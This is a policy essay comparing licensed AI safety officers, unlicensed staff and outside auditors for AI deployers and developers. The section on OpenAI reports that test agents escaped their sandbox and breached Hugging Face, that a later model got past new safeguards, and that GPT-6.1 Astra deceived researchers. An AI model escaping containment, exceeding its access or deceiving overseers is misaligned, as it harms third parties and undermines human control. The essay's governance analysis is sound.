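Sharma's opening example may apply better to deployers than to engineers. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help with the disease, some built, tested and put into use within four weeks. One review examined 62 models for diagnosing COVID or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames the engineers for poor data and weak methods. But hospitals decided to use such tools on patients, and one tool was screening 1,300 people a day across sixteen hospitals. An officer could have asked how well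 a tool had worked on patients like theirs without understanding its code. It's harder to say whether the officer would have insisted on an answer in 2020, with the wards full and half the staff sick. Deployers are often under pressure from people who need help urgently, and refusing a tool that works can hurt those people too.

The deployer's officer has an advantage over the engineer because they are closer to the people the system might harm. A hospital's safety officer, for example, works in the same building as the patients. Mittelstadt notes that developers may never see the effects of their decisions, and that professionals tend to behave less ethically when they are far from the people they might harm.

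### The warnings at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in 2026 support the claim about commercial pressure. Two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by Business Standard. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The Times saw messages between the employees and the executives, but the claim that OpenAI took no extra precautions comes from the employees.

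A fuller Chinese account of the investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and felt the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. A spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. The two employees could evidently reach the people in charge, but they don't seem to have had any power to delay a test.

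In July, months after the emails, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data. OpenAI was running the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. The company admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed the immediate problems and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident didn't know the significance of what the internal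 team had seen in May.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

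The company then paused some training and began to require monitoring for a much wider range of tests. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure under which staff who receive an alert must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed signs in May and June.

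The changes required substantial compute and staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company is bearing the cost, and quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that getting AI safety right matters more than "any company's momentum." AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work in August.

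AsiaOne's article also describes years of earlier warnings to OpenAI's leaders and board. Those warnings were about protecting the company's secrets from spies and competitors, not monitoring agents, but some staff formed a similar impression of management's priorities. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI said it invests heavily in its security program.

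In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and onto the internet, and it paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company then confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests.

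OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required a licensed officer to approve it. That counts against the claim that a company under commercial pressure can't restrain itself. But OpenAI made the decision about ten weeks after the break-in became public, while state attorneys general were investigating, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do without outside scrutiny.

### What an officer could have changed

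An officer with authority only over deployments could have done nothing about the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was still testing the models, and the one that did most of the damage was a research model it never intended to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes the same gap in the EU's AI Act, whose duty to report serious incidents begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. Sharma's exemption for research could create another gap. A safety officer at a hospital that used OpenAI's products would have had no say over the tests either.

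If OpenAI had employed a licensed officer with authority over internal tests, the officer's best chance to intervene would have come with the two employees' emails. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run them on these tests. An officer who had to approve risky tests could have refused until it did, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

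OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate knowing what to look for, so the monitors available in the spring might have done worse, but even a much less sensitive system would have been better than none.

In this case a licence might have strengthened the officer's resolve, since a professional duty is supposed to outweigh a release schedule. The employees who wrote the emails seem to have understood the problem well enough without a licence, but they needed someone with the authority to act on it. Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, even its internal Safety Advisory Group could only recommend delaying a release, and the company's leaders made the final decision.

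A licensed officer might not have handled the 27 June alert any better. The on-call staff considered stopping the test and decided against it, which looks like a mistake of judgment rather than a lack of authority. An officer who saw the same alert might have been more cautious because they would be personally accountable for the decision, or they might have reached the same conclusion.

Stop authority doesn't help an officer who doesn't know that anything is wrong, and the people handling the July incident didn't understand what their colleagues had seen in late May. A legal right to information, like the Canadian actuary's, helps only if the officer knows what to ask for or the staff realize what they should pass on. Nobody at OpenAI knew for days that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, so an officer would have had no reason to order a stop during that time.

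OpenAI's 30-minute rule deals with some of this without a licence. Staff who are unsure about an alert must now pause the work unless they can show that the alert is false. The rule gives that responsibility to whoever is on call, which is safer than waiting to reach one particular officer. But it is company policy, so OpenAI can rewrite it the next time a model is late. If a legislature required an officer's approval, the company could not remove that requirement itself.

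## The case for unlicensed safety staff or outside auditors

A legislature could require a safety officer's approval for each deployment without restricting who may hold the post. It could also leave the organization's staffing alone and send in outside auditors. Supporters of either approach can accept Sharma's point that commercial pressure distorts safety decisions, but they doubt that licensing individual employees is the way to deal with it.

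### A named person without a licence

The best argument for unlicensed staff is that a safety officer's power comes from the post. Radiation safety officers and Qualified Persons have power because the law penalizes organizations that go without them, and neither job requires a personal licence. A legislature could likewise penalize AI deployers that have no safety officer, and let each deployer choose someone competent.

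Appointing unlicensed safety staff would be much faster than building a licensed profession. A hospital could appoint someone next month, perhaps a pharmacist, a senior nurse or the doctor who runs its records system. It could ask for a voluntary certificate in AI governance as evidence of training. EU privacy law already works roughly like this, since it requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge but does not require the officer to hold a licence.

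### The four layers of the White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," also relies on people without licences. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its wording, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

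1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models don't break into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems. The company must "empower" this team, which could mean anything from stop authority to a larger budget.
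3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls and monitoring work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. It also oversees the response to any problems.

The fourth layer, a board committee, could matter most in a case like OpenAI's. An internal team worried about unmonitored tests could take its concerns to directors who weren't managing the release schedule.

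The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

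The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit against. The auditors could spend that month helping to write the standards, but then they would be checking their own work. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the companies and the government have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls will monitor.

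The government announced no means of enforcing the accord, according to Duball. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) still considers it a positive step in many ways. The accord got six competitors to promise the same structure within weeks of a crisis, and Congress rarely moves that fast, but a company that misses the January deadline will face embarrassment at most.

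### What the law asks of deployers

Unlike the accord, the EU's AI Act binds hospitals and banks when they use a high-risk system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. NiFhaolain and colleagues found this duty in the draft, and the final version kept it. The Act doesn't require a licence, an exam or a particular job title.

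Under the Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that these overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. This duty to stop falls on the organization, and the Act doesn't protect an overseer who wants to stop a system when the chief executive disagrees.

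These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but earlier that year the EU agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they may not cover the hospital's inbox agent. An agent that only books appointments probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides how urgently someone should read a message about chest pain might count as emergency triage, which is on the list, or as a medical device.

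American federal agencies have a more senior version of the role. An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. Before using AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the agency must test it, assess its likely impact, and arrange for monitoring and human oversight. If the system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it.

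The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that complying would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to the agency's critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office. This is a strange power to give a safety officer, because it lets the officer keep a system running that would otherwise have to stop, though it does require a named person to give written reasons.

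The memo also expects chief AI officers to promote the use of AI. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would therefore depend partly on an official whose job includes getting more AI into hospitals. Canada limits who can be an insurer's actuary to avoid roughly this problem.

### Safety officers and internal auditors at AI companies

Anthropic created a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate for release. The officer also handled staff reports that the company was breaking the policy and had to tell the board about serious breaches.

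In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job of safety officer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to ignore than a compliance manager three levels down, and would be awkward to dismiss. But a chief science officer helps to create the models that the safety officer must judge. The post also exists only because of a company policy, which Anthropic has revised several times.

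In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies set up internal audit teams like those in banks. Internal auditors check whether the company's risk management works, but they don't run the safety tests or approve releases. They report to the board rather than to senior management.

Schuett argues for an internal audit team partly because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them, and after release the company may struggle to prevent harm. A board that hears about safety only from the managers who want to release the model may have a poor idea of the risk. An internal audit team could correct that, find written practices that staff don't follow, and give whistleblowers someone to talk to.

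He also admits that senior management can capture an internal audit team, that audits add friction, and that they help only if the auditors are good enough to spot what isn't working. A licence might help with the last problem, but only if the exam tested the right things.

### The hospital with a named officer

A hospital that chose unlicensed safety staff might give the job to a senior nurse who knows how frightened patients write. It would put her authority in writing, including the power to switch the AI agent off. Every morning, a small team could send the agent old messages, some about chest pain, and compare its answers with what a clinician would have done.

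After the vendor's update made the agent treat those messages as routine, the next morning's test would probably catch the change. The nurse could switch the agent off before lunch and send the messages back to the clinics. She could also report to a committee of the hospital's board, as the accord's internal teams are meant to do. American hospital boards often have a quality and safety committee, so this needn't add a layer of management.

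But the hospital might have a named officer and still not do the job this well. It could give the title to an IT manager who already has two other roles, name nobody to cover for holidays, and send the agent four test messages a month. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving each appointment, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for radiation safety officers, but it would then need its own standard of competence.

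### Checking from outside

A nurse who switches off an AI agent still works for the hospital that bought it. Supporters of outside auditing think no job title can remove this conflict of interest, so they want safety judgments made by someone whose career doesn't depend on the organization.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Outside auditors would verify the most advanced AI developers' claims about safety and security, and check each developer's practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Some contributors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they may benefit if companies buy more audits.

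The audits would cover the whole company, including AI systems that it uses only internally, so they could have covered OpenAI's hacking tests. An officer with authority only over deployments could not have reviewed those tests. Auditors would see how the company trains its models, makes safety decisions and uses its computing power, and they could interview staff. An auditor who interviewed the right people at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have heard the warnings that executives set aside.

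Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels," which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. This is the best that current practice achieves, and they propose it as a starting point for every leading developer. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. This is the near-term goal for the few most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at the top two levels.

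An audit of an AI company goes out of date quickly, since the company can change a model the following week. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things like management and safety culture, return after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

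They would also protect the auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting a new job.

The proposal still relies on credentials, since it includes an accreditation program for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the program, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

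### Licensing the verifier

Some American lawmakers would go further and license the checking organizations. In one version, a state authorizes private bodies called independent verification organizations. The state decides what results it wants, and the organizations develop the tests. AI companies apply voluntarily. Those that pass get a seal of approval, which they keep only while they meet the standard, and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. The state revokes the licence of any verification organization that is no longer independent enough from the industry.

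The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The foundation, a think tank, expects former AI engineers and insurance experts to set up such organizations, each of which would build a track record. They could avoid the limits on government pay that worry Sharma.

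The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo verification. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal under secretary would license and oversee the verification organizations. Developers who broke the law could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would not license developers' employees.

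Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. It also requires outside evaluators, but Hashim notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that they would need no licence and could certify themselves. The government could never set standards for them. They would only have to register with the Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

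Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim dislikes the bill overall but thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on company security.

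Bullock's argument is a good one, and it means that someone still has to decide who is qualified to check an AI system, even when the auditors are outsiders. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

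### The hospital with an outside auditor

An outsider could audit at least three things for the hospital, and the frontier proposal concentrates on the one least directly connected to its patients, the company that trained the underlying model. A clean report would give the hospital some evidence about that company's security and honesty, but it wouldn't show whether the inbox agent recognizes when a patient is describing chest pain but calls it heartburn.

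An auditor could also examine the vendor's agent. Desai describes a new service, offered jointly by the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC, that combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. In the earlier example, the faulty update arrived two months after launch. If the vendor had passed its test at launch, the next test would come about a month after the update, and the agent would mishandle messages until then unless somebody noticed.

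Finally, an auditor could visit the hospital. The Joint Commission, a private organization that accredits most American hospitals, typically surveys them about every three years. In 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. A surveyor could ask who tests the agent, read the results and talk to nurses about the drafts. This could reveal that the IT manager runs only four test messages a month, a problem the hospital's staff might never acknowledge on their own, but it would not help on the afternoon of the update.

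Outside auditing looks much better for a small clinic. A practice with six doctors can't employ a good AI safety officer. An auditor who has seen the same agent in forty other clinics might already know what goes wrong with it.

### Where the answers differ

Insiders usually have better access to information. The hospital's nurse can watch how her colleagues use the drafts and hear them complain in the corridor, while an auditor depends more on records and arranged interviews. A licence wouldn't change what the nurse can see, though a law could give her a right to ask for records. But an auditor may gain access to a vendor that would tell a single hospital nothing.

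Auditors also need records made at the time of the events. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without such records and truly independent verification, the oversight in the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. For an auditor in March to work out what went wrong in January, the hospital would have to keep each message and a record of what the agent did with it and which version of the agent was running.

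An in-house officer can check the agent every day, unlike an auditor who visits every quarter or every three years. The automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose would narrow this difference, but someone must still be on duty to read the alerts.

Under almost every arrangement, the organization pays the people who check it. It pays the safety officer's salary, with or without a licence, and usually the auditor's fee. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators so long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would prevent developers from openly buying a favourable result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to go easy on them. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. In-house inspectors face a similar conflict, as with the Boeing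 employees who inspect aircraft on behalf of the aviation regulator.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

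The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the safety of an AI agent. Even so, the result is stronger evidence than any that supporters of licensing have offered for their proposal, and it came from changing the auditors' incentives, not their qualifications.

The outside approach differs most clearly from the other two in who has the power to stop a release. Auditors normally report and leave someone else to act, which under the accord would be the company. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, summarizes the FRONTIER Act as letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal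 court to block the model.

None of these powers would help with the inbox agent. Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A few missed heart attacks at a hospital would not come close to meeting those criteria, so somebody there has to be able to switch the agent off.

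A licensed officer could do that, but so could an unlicensed one if the law gave the post the same authority. Licensing would improve on simply naming someone only if a licensed professional were more willing to use the switch or better at knowing when to use it.

### Using both

Inside staff and outside auditors may need each other. An auditor needs someone inside the organization to keep records, answer questions and fix what the audit finds, and that person needs an outside opinion that the board can't easily dismiss as one employee's grudge. Schuett recommends that AI companies coordinate internal and external checks, which auditors call combined assurance. The White House accord also includes both kinds of checks.

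*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law for advanced AI developers, supports a related division of labor. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the disclosures. The report presents this partly as a way to learn, because AI changes so fast that detailed rules written today might be wrong.

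At the hospital, the nurse would run the morning tests and control the switch, and an outside auditor would review her results once or twice a year. The auditor would also send the agent test messages that neither the nurse nor the vendor had seen. If managers switched the agent back on over the nurse's objection, the auditor would find that in the log and report it to the board, which couldn't reassign the auditor as it could an employee.

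This would cost more than either check alone, and each person may count on the other to catch mistakes, as with the Kansas City walkway. A nurse who knows an auditor is coming in June may test less carefully in May, and the auditor may trust her results because she seems conscientious. The hospital would have to say exactly which tests each must do, and the auditor would have to repeat some of the nurse's tests.

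## The case against licensing AI safety staff

A hospital could authorize a nurse to switch off its AI agent without requiring her to pass a state licensing exam. Critics of licensing doubt that anyone could write a good exam, and they point out that a similar licence for software engineers failed. They also worry about the cost to small organizations, and that employers would use a licensed officer for appearances or as someone to blame.

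### Whether there is anything to examine

A licensing exam needs questions with agreed answers. Radiation safety officers can be tested on dose limits that are set by law and used throughout their field. But there is no accepted figure for how many old messages a hospital should test an inbox agent on before launching it.

Choi (2024), a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, asks in *AI Malpractice* how a court should judge the people who built an AI model that hurt someone. Juries normally decide whether a defendant took reasonable care. In malpractice cases against doctors, the jury must instead accept the profession's own customs, and Sharma wants the same standard for engineers.

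Choi would extend that treatment to an occupation only if its work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, even competent practitioners have bad outcomes, and society can't do without the service. He thinks AI builders clearly cause some unavoidable harm, but he is less sure how much judgment they use. They choose many of a model's initial settings by trial and error, guided "more by folk wisdom than by scientific understanding." Testing is more orderly, since builders can hold back some of the data and count how often the model gets the right answer on it. But the held-back data may not resemble the real world, and a paragraph written by the model is harder to score than a yes-or-no answer. Choi concludes that AI testing "is not yet a mature science."

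Choi also doubted in 2024 that society depended on AI. He compared AI with early aviation, when American law made aircraft operators pay for the harm a crash caused even if they had been careful. He would apply the same rule, called strict liability, to AI for now, and a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agrees. His doubt about dependence is less convincing now that a cancer center's patients reach a voice agent before a nurse, and some of them depend on it.

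Critics of licensing can't accept all of Choi's argument, though, because he treats uncertainty as a reason to have professions. Courts developed the malpractice rule when medicine had little prestige and doctors disagreed about how to practise it. A licence is most useful when experts agree enough to recognize incompetence but not enough to specify a procedure. If they agreed exactly how to test an inbox agent, a regulator could write the procedure down and any careful employee could follow it without a licence.

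AI safety work at hospitals and banks may not yet have settled customs. Suppose a patient sues over a missed message about chest pain. The hospital's expert might testify that 20 test messages per category is customary, and the patient's expert might say 2,000, but neither would have much established practice to cite. Choi adds that courts can treat an unlicensed occupation as a profession and can decline to treat a licensed one that way, so licensing safety officers wouldn't settle how courts judge them.

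Sharma thinks Choi stops too soon, because changing the standard that courts apply is unlikely to reform AI development unless the field also gets self-governing institutions and a different culture. Dennis Frailey argued similarly in *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999) that licensing forces a field to define and organize its knowledge. He also pointed out that people value college degrees even though they guarantee nothing. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty before licensing can start. But the first people to qualify would have the public's trust before the standards deserved it.

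### The licence that software engineers ignored

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. Donald Bagert predicted that year that other states would soon follow if Texas gave final approval, according to a software newsletter that CFCSEIC circulated.

The Texas engineering board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, to help with its licensing exam. *Not Now, Not Like This*, an account of the ACM council's reasons for refusing, describes how an advisory panel asked the board's representatives why they wanted the licence. "To assure the public safety," they replied. The panel decided that no licence could do that, because programming had no equivalent of building codes and nobody knew how to devise a test that would identify people fit to approve a safe design.

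Some panelists wanted to help anyway, because they thought licences were inevitable or hoped licensing would make the field mature. The council feared that the ACM's involvement would "lull people into thinking we do know how" to protect the public. It voted against licensing in May 1999, and in June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had become too involved in the Texas plan.

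Before withdrawing, the council had also set up a task force on software that can endanger lives, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. The task force unanimously opposed licensing under the existing system for engineers. Knight and Leveson give the reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* Some were specific to that system. Candidates would first have had to pass a general engineering exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, for example. Others would apply just as well to AI:

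- Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, so it would have been out of date most of the time.
- They had switched entirely to multiple-choice questions after candidates challenged their marks, and a multiple-choice test can't measure much of the skill involved.
- The pass mark aimed at minimal competence. A higher one would have shut out people whom employers badly needed.

Nearly every state also exempted engineers who worked for a company. The licence would therefore have missed almost everyone who wrote dangerous software.

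A national licensing exam for software engineers was first offered in 2013. The Texas board had developed it with engineering societies, including the National Society of Professional Engineers. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. NCEES, the council that runs the engineering exams, reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. It withdrew this one after April 2019, a decision the society reported in *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

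This history is a large part of why Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, expected little from licensing AI developers. Hadley, a data scientist at the research institute RTI International, rated nine policies. Licensing or certifying developers got "high" for barriers to adoption, "low" for likelihood of voluntary adoption, and "medium" for potential impact. Only audits before deployment and accountability afterwards got "high" for impact. Hadley doubted that individual developers could do much alone, and noted that data scientists were still working out what their job was.

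The ratings are one researcher's judgment of the literature, and they put licences and voluntary certificates in the same row. Low voluntary use is a serious problem for a certificate, but it makes little sense as an objection to a licence, which is mandatory. Hadley also rated the barriers to audits as "high". Four years later, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of major AI developers, with the companies' support, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as law by August. High barriers can evidently be overcome, though this example concerns audits rather than licences.

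David Parnas, a software engineer who has argued for licensing for decades, has a better explanation of the failure. In *Software Engineering* (2021), he points out that laws reserve certain work in traditional professions for licensed people. Software had almost no such laws, which made any progress on licensing "almost inconsequential." An engineer had little reason to study for an exam that employers could ignore. Parnas would also test what candidates can do rather than what they know, because much of what software developers know goes out of date within a few years.

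He seems right about the low turnout for the exam. A law requiring every large hospital to employ a licensed AI officer would raise it, since hospitals would have to hire people who had passed. But the ACM rejected the licence 14 years before anyone could see how few people would take the exam, and it doubted that the exam could measure safety at all, which more candidates wouldn't have resolved. The security expert Bruce Schneier, responding to Sharma's proposal in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), saw the appeal of licensing but wasn't sure it was feasible.

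### A full-time officer for six doctors

Suppose a clinic with six doctors uses an AI agent to sort its messages, and the agent needs two hours of checking a week. A licensed safety officer who costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits would cost the clinic $25,000 per doctor, or about $1,500 for each hour of checking. A hospital with 500 doctors would pay $300 per doctor for the same officer. The clinic would also have nobody to switch the agent off when its officer went on holiday, unless it paid for a second officer.

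Most of that would also be spent on an unlicensed officer. The licence might be cheap. Knight and Leveson found that most states charged engineers between $80 and $200 a year. Insurance could cost more, because licensed people can be sued for malpractice, and premiums in some professions ran as high as $50,000 a year even for someone with a good record. Those figures are more than twenty years old, but a premium of that size would add a third to the clinic's bill.

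A licence also makes officers scarce, at least at first, because a new profession starts with no members. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals. If 500 people qualified each year, putting one in every hospital would take 12 years and leave none for banks or insurers. The clinic would be competing with all of them for officers. This shortage would add to any effects on pay and quality, which economists have measured in other licensed jobs.

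Employers can object even to rules that only restrict a job title. Slashdot reported that in 2022 technology companies in Alberta, which had an obvious interest in looser rules, complained that Canada's restrictions on who may be called a software engineer made it harder to compete for staff.

A state could get officers quickly by licensing people on their experience. Texas did something like this for software engineers, according to Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*. Applicants needed nine references and 16 years of engineering experience, or fewer years if they had certain degrees. Nobody has supervised AI agents for 16 years, so a state would have to accept much less experience, which would make the licence much weaker evidence of competence.

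Two changes to the proposal would reduce the cost. The first is to require an officer only where the risk is high, much as Hadley suggested a narrow mandate for particular roles, products or industries. A clinic whose agent only gives out opening hours wouldn't need one. A threshold based on the organization's size would be simpler to apply, but it would exempt the six-doctor clinic even if its agent decided which chest pains were urgent. However, deployers will try to stay under a risk threshold. The clinic might call its agent a drafting tool by having a doctor click "approve" on every message without reading it.

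The other change is to let organizations share an officer, as small drug companies share a Qualified Person. Twenty clinics that each needed two hours a week would fill a 40-hour job and pay $7,500 each. If they all used the same agent, the officer could test each update once for all of them. But a bad update would then affect all twenty at once, so the officer would need a way to switch the agents off remotely, or a deputy at each clinic with permission to do it. The deputies needn't be licensed. Knight and Leveson point out that on building and road projects, only the engineer who authorizes the design needs a licence, however many people worked on it.

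Sharing a safety officer among several organizations resolves most of the objection about cost, but it makes the officer less of an insider. Someone who visits for two hours a week won't hear much of what the nurses say about the AI agent. On the other hand, an officer with twenty clients depends less on keeping any one of them.

### An officer for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded after Congress banned discrimination at work. In *Working Law* (2016), she explains how organizations can shape the law that is supposed to control them.

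The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination but didn't say what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible signs of compliance, such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from one company to the next, and in the process they reinterpreted the law to suit management. A discrimination complaint might become a personality clash for a manager to smooth over. Judges saw the same policies and procedures everywhere and came to accept them as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this last step "legal endogeneity," meaning that the law takes its meaning from the organizations it regulates.

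Symbolic compliance of this kind can happen without a conspiracy, and most of the people involved may believe in what they are doing. *Laurie Edelman Scholarship and Mentorship in Action*, a piece about Edelman's work, warns against inferring that an organization complies "from the presence of ineffective symbolic structures."

AI safety meets many of the conditions in Edelman's theory. A law might require hospitals to use AI with "adequate" oversight, and nobody would be sure what that meant. Outsiders can't easily measure the harm that a safety officer prevents. The officers would work out what "adequate" meant at conferences and in training courses, and they would naturally prefer a definition that their employers could accept. After ten years it might mean a signed form and an annual course, and a hospital sued over a missed heart attack could present the form as evidence of adequate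 oversight.

A licence could make the problem of false assurance worse. Judges and patients would probably find a form more convincing if a licensed officer had signed it, even if the officer tested only four messages a month. The ACM's council feared the same kind of false assurance.

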